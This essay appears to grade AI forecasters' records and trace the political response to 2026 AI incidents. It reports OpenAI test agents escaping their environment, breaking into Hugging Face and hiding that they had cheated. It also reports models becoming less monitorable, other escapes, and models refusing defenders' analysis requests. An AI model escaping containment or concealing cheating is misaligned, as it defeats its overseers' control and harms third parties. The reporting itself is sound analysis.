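AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades other people's predictions against criteria stated for each, and two AI models check the verdicts. As of September, only one of the five settled predictions was a hit. The misses include forecasts by Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI,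 said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. However, the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are probably worse than average.

### Predictions of failure and misalignment

Almost all of these predictions are about what AI can do and how fast AI companies grow. None of the ledger's 11 forecasts or the eight verdicts on Aschenbrenner is about an AI doing harm. State of AI's breakdown by topic covers 57 predictions, and only three concern safety (two hits and a miss). Yet the warnings that matter most are about misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers or users did not intend.

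*AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and Google's Gemini told one to die. The prediction excluded behaviour that a user had deliberately prompted. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. Users had provoked some of this but not all, and AI Futures Project left it unclear whether the prediction had failed. A grader with less stake in the result might well have said it had. If it did fail, *AI 2027* overestimated how well AI would behave, which is not the error its critics usually allege.

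They also expected the leading American laboratory to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. In the August update they judged that it wasn't, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic could not yet secure their systems against their own AI agents.

According to the Hamburg tracker, risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in spring 2026, about a year before a fictional model does so in the scenario. This was an important early success for the forecast, but it is evidence about dangerous ability, not misalignment, because a model that finds flaws when asked is doing what its user wants.

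The AI Digest's respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the contrast with the test scores is noticeable. OpenAI rates its own models, and it made a fourth question, about persuasion, void by deleting that category.

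Even these ratings measure what a model could do, not whether it would disobey. Hardly anyone has a scored record of forecasting whether AI systems would deceive or resist their developers, though this is the question on which people who warn about AI most want authority.

AI forecasters have a weaker record on how people would respond to AI than on the technology itself. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that the technical claims mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves and the rise of AI assistants. His political and cultural predictions included a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. Advice on regulation depends on predicting how governments and voters will react, and a good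 record on capabilities doesn't show that a forecaster can do that.

### The older warnings

The early writing on AI safety, by contrast, is about misalignment but contains few dates and fewer probabilities. After the 2026 break-ins, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute from 2011 to 2015, asked Claude models to judge how prescient four pre-2015 documents had been.

The models rated a paper Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as mostly right about the nature of the problem but mostly wrong about the kind of technology involved. They rated Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper similarly. It argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and people have now observed some of those tendencies in systems quite unlike the ones Omohundro had in mind. The fourth document was a 2013 conversation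 that included Yudkowsky, Amodei and Muehlhauser. Yudkowsky was "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room", according to Muehlhauser's summary of the verdict.

This is a reasonable first look, but it is weak evidence. Muehlhauser chose documents that people still consider significant, did not check the assessments, and was reviewing people in his own circle. Amodei now runs the company that makes Claude. The models also had information about how things had turned out, so hindsight bias is a risk, as it was with Rwanda.

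Many early authors were also wrong about the technology. They imagined programs that would rewrite their own code in pursuit of a fixed goal, but developers trained networks on vast amounts of human writing. The resulting models can discuss ethics fluently and still misbehave. An author who foresaw the misbehaviour but not the kind of machine deserves credit for the general argument, but less trust about which safeguards will work.

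Yudkowsky's earliest predictions did have dates. In 1999 he expected nanotechnology no later than 2010, and thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he wrote that his small team would build an AI surpassing humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Both forecasts were confident and badly wrong. They belong in his track record, but they are a poor guide to his present judgement because he was about 20 and has long since disowned much of what he wrote then.

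Yudkowsky's only hit in the AI Forecast Ledger is his bet with the researcher Paul Christiano over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did, after Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at about 8%. Both thought it would probably not happen. The result favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one, which is weak evidence of special insight.

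### Grading the sceptics

The psychologist Gary Marcus, the best-known critic of claims about rapid AI progress, should face the same test. His most famous statement, the March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", set no date by which progress would stop, so it is as hard to score as a vague warning, though progress since then has plainly gone against its title. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted great advances by AI in mathematics, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts. Marcus was wrong about this. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had settled hundreds of other open questions.

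Marcus also correctly predicted, at the start of 2025, that AI agents would stay unreliable that year outside narrow uses. Altman had predicted that agents would join the workforce, which the ledger lists as a miss, while *AI 2027* had predicted that they would be impressive but unreliable. Marcus has an open bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI will manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

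Many others also expected AI to progress more slowly in mathematics than it did. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd, who expects very advanced AI soon, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In Todd's comparison, almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) most of all. Company leaders mostly expected advances too early, but only by a year or so. Todd is judging Todd's own side as well as others, which could bias the comparison, but the article lists Todd's own misses and most of the figures are easy to check.

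### Credit where a record seemed to earn it

Dylan Matthews gives AI warners credit for their record. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. He wrote afterwards that speculation about AI was distracting them from helping the poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says it is now extremely obvious that he was wrong.

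Matthews gives several reasons. People he met there, such as Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, had staked their careers on AI becoming important. Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, made very accurate predictions for 2025, coming 3rd and 14th among the AI Digest's 421 respondents. Aschenbrenner had projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and companies were on course to invest $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews now trusts this community "much, much more", but he has only moved from dismissing its members' predictions of 30% annual economic growth to being extremely sceptical of them.

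Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work. He discloses this, and his praise is still harder to give than a lifelong supporter's would be, because he has to admit a public error. But his employer has given money to many of the people he is praising, and his colleagues very likely influenced him.

Matthews's recollections are also selective. He says he does not remember everyone he met in 2015, and those he names are people who later became prominent. Someone at the same conference who made a bad bet on another technology, or forecast an AI disaster for 2020, would be much easier to forget. He does mention one group that was badly wrong, the Extropians, who were futurists in the 1990s. In his account, the people who became prominent were right mostly about AI becoming powerful and important. He says explicitly that failing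 to share their exact view of the dangers, on which they disagreed with one another, was not his mistake.

### Near-term accuracy and the risk of extinction

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. It is the best test so far of whether people who forecast AI well over a year or two also tend to see a high risk of catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. If the more accurate forecasters had tended to see a high risk, that would have been a reason to take the risk more seriously.

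The AI questions alone look better for the worried. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts also did better at predicting AI's progress on four tests:

| | Experts' probability of what happened | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
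| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four events should count as little more than one prediction, because all four happened largely because language models improved faster than expected. Together they favour the experts by perhaps 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the events were separate. Experts and superforecasters were both surprised, and they were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Neither group beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

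The AI Digest survey gives no more support. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later, though the later group did very slightly better.

A good forecasting record might be only weakly linked to accuracy about extinction, because the published records mostly test predictions of how capable AI will become. The chance of extinction also depends on whether capable systems will be misaligned, whether anyone will notice in time, and what governments will do then, so someone could forecast every benchmark perfectly and still be wrong about extinction by a factor of a hundred.

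Published estimates of AI risk differ widely. Amodei has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes this as an estimate of human extinction, which is not quite what he said, and contrasts it with experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Some of the gap therefore comes from people answering different questions. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions and could cheaply serve as graders or rival forecasters. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that nobody yet knows how far this skill carries over to other kinds of questions.

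In a separate project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions that could be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. They estimated that the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

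## Who gained a hearing after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took about a week to notice. Many AI forecasters fear this kind of event, though this one was on a small scale. By early August, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute had disclosed similar incidents in their own tests.

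The break-ins allow a partial test of whether a warning brings authority, because the people who gave the warnings are easy to identify, and lawmakers explained in letters and hearings why they were acting. The test is partial because OpenAI did not admit responsibility until July 21, and honours, jobs and laws usually take longer than five months. The break-ins did little lasting damage, so they cannot settle whether AI might one day kill everyone.

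### How much the incident vindicated

The day after OpenAI's admission, Kahn and Forlini wrote in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years and that many people had shrugged the predictions off. Peter Wallich, formerly of the AI Security Institute, told them that people had often dismissed misalignment as science fiction. After outside investigators had reported, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026).

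Mowshowitz has a point. Writers on AI safety had long described systems that cheat to reach a goal, get round restrictions and hide what they have done. But few had given a date or a probability, and many had said much the same thing, as officials had about terrorism before 2001. The incident is therefore good evidence that people who dismissed such behaviour as fantasy were wrong, though it hardly helps anyone choose among those who took it seriously but disagree about how great the danger is and what to do about it.

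The July agents' behavior is also weak evidence about extinction. They were trying to cheat on a test, which is far less serious than killing anyone. Most people who fear extinction would reply that they never expected malice, only a powerful system pursuing some other goal without regard for people. That is fair, but it means the agents' behavior supports only the first step of the argument and doesn't test the later ones.

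### Where the warners stood before July

Talk of AI catastrophe had faded by the time of the incidents. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and the public then moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

The best-known warners, however, already had an audience before the incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo had published *AI 2027*, and Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

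Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky founded, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Interviewed for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky accepted that the book's tone might put some readers off, but said that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening". Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the book's admirers ranged from the actress Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress.

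METR and Redwood Research were less famous but had better access to the companies. METR's founders had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in 2023. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, had published research with Anthropic. The campaign group ControlAI had lobbied politicians instead, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

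All of them therefore started with much more standing than someone like Edward Daffarn at Grenfell Tower, which partly explains any later success.

### A forecaster before the Senate

On September 30 a Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing on "rogue AI". The witnesses included Kokotajlo, METR's president Chris Painter, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests whether AI models deceive people. A law professor and an executive from an industrial cybersecurity firm also testified, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

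Kokotajlo was the only one of them known mainly for forecasting. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he introduced himself as someone who had forecast AI for OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He mentioned his record only once, when he told the senators that the period of readable AI reasoning appeared to be ending, "as I predicted it would". Researchers had been able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself while working on a problem.

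*AI 2027* predicted this change for March 2027, when a fictional company's models start to reason in a form that people cannot read. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. So the change seems to be coming, possibly a little early. But it is not complete, since outside investigators learned much of what they know about the July attack by reading the agents' reasoning.

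In Liu's account, the senators did not take up Kokotajlo's record. Senator Ruben Gallego, who was interested in the same problem, asked Hobbhahn how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months" and explained that researchers had already seen this in an OpenAI model the year before. It was sensible to ask someone who tests models, because the behavior no longer had to be forecast.

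Kokotajlo relied more on an insider than on his own record. He twice quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher still at OpenAI, who had admitted that he barely looked at raw computer code any more and had warned that models would "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". Kokotajlo also added a forecast to his record, giving a 50% chance that companies will have automated the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028.

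He asked for much more openness about incidents inside AI companies and for computing power to be moved away from automating AI research. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to perhaps 10%. Neither proposal had become law by December. Testifying clearly brought him more attention, but as a witness he could only answer questions, so he had even less power than Brooksley Born, who could ask them as a member of the financial crisis inquiry.

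### The investigators OpenAI let in

Soon after the attack, METR asked for independent investigations of the causes of such incidents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI agreed to work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. According to METR (2026), two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood for a total of six days, and METR took no payment. They looked mostly at the period from July 7 to 13, and their scope excluded earlier incidents, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's internal investigation.

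In 2022 Cotra argued publicly that ordinary training methods would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures, and her forecasts for 2025 were among the most accurate in the AI Digest's survey. But nothing suggests that OpenAI let the team in because of its members' predictions. OpenAI needed people who could make sense of huge numbers of agents' messages and whose conclusions outsiders would believe. Japan's new nuclear regulator needed Kunihiko Shimazaki for similar reasons.

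The investigators used the opportunity to correct the public account of the attack. News reports had described it as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to hide that they had cheated. This account was more worrying, and the company under investigation was not the first to give it.

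METR publicly thanked OpenAI and said the access set "an excellent precedent". Kokotajlo told the Senate that the investigation was like visiting Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death while being blocked from asking about the other dinosaur escapes. Both reactions make sense, because no AI company had opened an incident like this to outsiders before, but six days on one of several incidents is not much. METR is also likely to be more polite because it needs a company's permission for its next investigation and Kokotajlo does not.

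In his written statement for the hearing, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter offered policymakers "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". He based this offer on what METR had witnessed, not on its past warnings.

Independent evaluators gained more access in the autumn. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

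Posts as assessors inside AI laboratories were the closest any of the warners had come to holding office by December. Assessors can see trouble before the public does, which no senator can. But the companies wrote the terms, and assessors cannot order anyone to stop a training run. The posts went to groups that already tested models professionally, while the people who issued the most famous warnings remained outside the laboratories.

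### Coxon's resignation

No one cited any earlier public forecasts by Jacob Coxon. He had done research for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months when he resigned. On September 8 he wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by 2030. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views two days later. The singer Sheryl Crow told her followers to take him seriously.

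Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out on the same day, so a mass audience heard similar warnings from two former OpenAI employees who had both put money at risk to speak. Kokotajlo had five years of published forecasts behind him, while Coxon had just quit. Solender (2026) credits Coxon with starting the frenzy that followed on Capitol Hill, in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The comparison is not quite fair to forecasters, because a resignation is news and Kokotajlo's was two years old.

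Several current Anthropic employees quickly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Their agreement probably mattered as much as the resignation, since readers could otherwise have dismissed Coxon as one unhappy employee.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he argued that the Hugging Face attack and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had since dried the ground. Many researchers had resigned over safety before, but few people outside the field had noticed. If Lambert is right, the attack created an audience for warnings in general, and that audience listened to whoever spoke at the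 right moment.

People had some reason to listen to Coxon, an insider who had seen how the companies work. He was plainly sincere, since he gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before an expected stock market flotation, but he offered readers little to help them judge whether he was right. The journalist Ian Krietzberg pointed out that he had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini complained that he named no project to stop and no law to pass. She thought a more specific post might already have led to some change.

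The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility.

### The company heads

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also given warnings. In 2023, both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gave no date or probability, so July's events could neither confirm nor refute it. Both men already had ample access to political leaders. A photograph from June 2026 shows Altman sitting beside President Trump at a meeting with G7 leaders.

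On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "Pacing the Frontier", which argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman agreed. Five days later Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, appealed to their authority in a newspaper-style commentary, *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026). The title makes the same argument as Coxon's post, that the people building AI are frightened and are in a position to judge the danger.

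Altman's company had lost control of the agents, but people still wanted to hear from him about how to prevent it from happening again. He could also choose his audience. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September 30 hearing, said Altman had declined his invitation. The officials who had opposed Born in 1998 also remained important after 2008, though some of them had to apologize first.

### What lawmakers cited

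The reasons that members of Congress gave are the most direct evidence of what moved them:

| Who | When | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Maria Cantwell, at a hearing | Late July | OpenAI's disclosure the week before |
| 30 House Democrats, in a letter to OpenAI | August 10 | The incidents themselves |
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, announcing a bill | September 3 | The Hugging Face attack |
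| Senator Richard Blumenthal, in a letter to OpenAI | September 9 | The attack, METR's findings and newly discovered incidents |
| Senator Hawley, in a letter to OpenAI | September 9 | OpenAI's own report, and warnings from Anthropic researchers |
| Dozens of members of both parties | From September 8 | Coxon's post and his colleagues' replies |

In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cantwell argued that government scientists should lead the testing of the most advanced models. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes the August letter and the Sanders announcement. The charity has ranked loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

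In his letter, Senator Blumenthal relied on METR's report, press investigations and the work of independent researchers who had found thousands of messages from OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). The letter contains no forecast, and the only warnings from safety researchers that he mentioned were about Astra, whose design they thought would make future investigations harder.

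Hawley used both kinds of evidence. He told Altman that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted his investigation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* quotes him as also writing that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) likewise describes these warnings as support for an inquiry into the incident.

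Lawmakers cited predictions that had not yet been tested, and none of these lawmakers is known to have pointed to an earlier prediction that had come true. In the passage Axios quotes, Hawley identified the forecasters by their employer. Hubinger had co-written an influential 2019 paper on how a trained system might hide its real aims, which would have been a better reason to listen to him than his job.

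This is partly because the sources are useful for different purposes. A senator questioning a company needs facts about what the company did, and a correct forecast doesn't add to those facts. Forecasts are more useful for judging how much worse the next incident could be, which Congress has barely begun to do.

### Bills, a pause and an election

Members of Congress made many proposals in September. Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, and to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill requiring developers to build in a "kill switch". Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause.

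Congressional leaders showed little urgency. When Solender wrote, the House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Several Democrats said they would act in 2027 if they won.

The Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring safety rules did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly. It considered strong legislation much more likely than before, though President Trump would still have to sign it. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so those who gave warnings have better prospects of legislation but no major federal law yet.

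OpenAI made the most concrete concession by delaying its own work. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it had paused some training of its newest models, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that this second pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. Reuters reported that OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, saying it had tightened security and barred internet access.

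Eleven days is far short of the halt Yudkowsky and Soares want. OpenAI attributed its August measures to the incident and the abilities of the forthcoming Astra. It did not credit people who had called for a pause, and it released Astra eight days after saying its largest run was on hold.

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, asking a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

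Public opinion moved less than the headlines imply. A YouGov poll in mid-September, after Coxon and the break-ins, found half of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race, up from 46% in April 2023. How much people cared probably changed more. An abstract worry became something that reporters asked their friends about and candidates had to discuss.

### Mythos and other causes

The American government had begun to change course before the July attack. In April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find flaws in software alarmed national security officials and bank regulators. In early June President Trump signed an order telling agencies to strengthen their networks against AI-powered attacks and inviting companies to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release. He ruled out mandatory licences, but later that week the government restricted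 exports of Mythos and its public version until Anthropic improved the safeguards. OpenAI said officials had also asked it to hold back one of its models.

This was a large shift for an administration whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". The incident had not happened yet, so it cannot have caused any of the shift. Warnings about misalignment also had little to do with it, since officials feared what Mythos could do when a user asked.

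ControlAI's American director, Connor Leahy, told Kahn and Forlini that people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit" about the OpenAI attack. But he too traced the security agencies' concern to Mythos and expected the attack to reinforce it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thought that the attack alone might not have led to regulation but that it came on top of other shocks. This fits John Kingdon's view that a disaster has more effect when similar events surround it.

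The timing suggests, roughly, that Mythos led to the White House's measures in June, while the attack prompted the questions to OpenAI, the outside investigation and the pause. Coxon and his colleagues seem to be the reason Congress was suddenly talking about extinction. Each cause strengthened the next, so nobody can say how much effect any of them would have had alone. Forlini also points to growing worries about jobs and data centres, and an election was coming.

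Campaign groups used the opportunity. On July 29, *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), hosted by the consumer group Public Citizen, told Congress that it had "a narrowing window to act" before a worse disaster. Such letters probably helped keep the subject under discussion in August, but lawmakers could already cite the incident itself, so it is hard to find a decision that changed because of the letters.

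### Marketing, self-interest and present harms

Many people suspect that companies warn about their own products in order to sell them, because a warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is very capable. Kahn and Forlini read even OpenAI's admission as partly "a subtle brag". Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected that OpenAI had failed to secure its laboratory, and thought Altman's claim that the system was "highly isolated" was an excuse or a marketing strategy.

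Sacks instead accuses leading companies of wanting complicated safety rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. Calls to slow down raise the same suspicion, because a general slowdown would favor the companies already ahead.

These charges have some force against company heads. Amodei and Altman have fortunes at stake, and they lose nothing by agreeing that the industry should slow down if no company does. But the charge of marketing fits the July disclosure badly, because few companies would choose the publicity that followed. OpenAI admitted that it had not noticed its own agents attacking another company, and it then faced a lawsuit and letters from senators of both parties. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) covers the senators' separate inquiries.

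The charges apply even less to the outside warners. Coxon gave up his shares, METR took no payment, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the research that the companies would be advertising. They have other interests, such as donations and book sales, but those don't make them promoters of OpenAI.

Others suspect a campaign. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative student paper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleges that a network of charities, research groups and political committees planned an effort to win support for a government slowdown of AI. Lambert agrees that there was some coordination. Coxon had arranged a story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to spread the word. But Lambert calls this normal practice and thinks nobody involved expected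 the post to spread so far. His account seems more likely, since a planned campaign would presumably have given Coxon something specific to ask for. Coordination would not make the warning wrong in any case, and every successful policy entrepreneur Kingdon described was organized.

Lambert's more serious objection is to treating past accuracy as grounds for future authority, and a good record on capabilities doesn't answer it. He grants that researchers at the leading companies "have been right again and again" about what AI would be able to do, and that they predicted this better than he did. But he doubts their belief that AI will rapidly improve itself until nobody can control it. He thinks they neglect human bottlenecks and the many things models do badly, and that working among like-minded colleagues distorts their judgement.

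Another group of critics thinks talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in 2023 in reply to the open letter asking for a pause. They pointed to exploited workers, the mass use of other people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. In 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of spreading fear that would lead to "terrible policy".

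The September hearing offers some support for both sides. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described how a human attacker had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He said that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. Congress could reduce this mundane problem now, and viral posts about the end of humanity do nothing to solve it. But Gaudette was able to explain it to senators at a hearing prompted by the rogue agents. Concerns about future and present AI can compete for attention, but here one seems to have drawn attention to the other.

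### Whether anyone can use a warning shot

Some safety researchers had hoped for an incident like this one. An AI warning shot reveals a danger without causing the full catastrophe, so it seems to offer the benefit of hindsight with less harm. Yudkowsky and Soares doubted this in "Will there be warning shots?", an August 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They argue that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes and leave people time to respond. Any survivable incident will therefore come from a weaker system, and people can always blame the weakness. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, they suggest, companies might treat the disaster as a reason to develop AI faster, saying that the world urgently needs better AI for defence or that a smarter model would have seen through the terrorist's request.

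They also expected people to get used to bad behaviour, so that an AI trying a little harder to escape than last year's model would no longer be news. They thought even a huge shock may change little, noting that governments did not ban the riskiest research on viruses although many scientists thought COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory.

Events after July partly contradict them. People took the incident seriously, and a company that might have minimized it adopted the term "warning shot". But some people did conclude that the world needed more powerful AI, or at least fewer restrictions on it. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because the requests looked like hacking, so the company used a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need open models without such limits. Andrew Lohn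 of Georgetown University said that American policy should support open models able to compete with China's.

Both men were responding to a real problem, but their remedy would also give more people capable hacking tools. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead.

Rivalry with China pushes in the same direction. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst said at the September hearing. Anyone who believes that will see a demonstration of what AI agents can do as a reason to have the best ones. Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His doubt is reasonable, but the government could forbid rogue agents and still race to build powerful ones that obey.

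Yudkowsky and Soares thought a warning shot could help if people in government were ready for it. Their example was the American invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted long before the September 11 attacks gave them an opportunity. Hawley and Blumenthal were ready in this sense because they had introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, ten months before the break-in. Blumenthal's letter to Altman presented the incident as a reason to pass it. The bill would require advanced systems to go through government evaluation, which is much less than the international halt Yudkowsky and Soares want.

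Kokotajlo told the Senate that if the companies' promises to slow down are sincere, progress towards automated AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic should visibly slow. In its November update, two months after Amodei's essay, his group still estimated that AI's effect on its own development was ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*.
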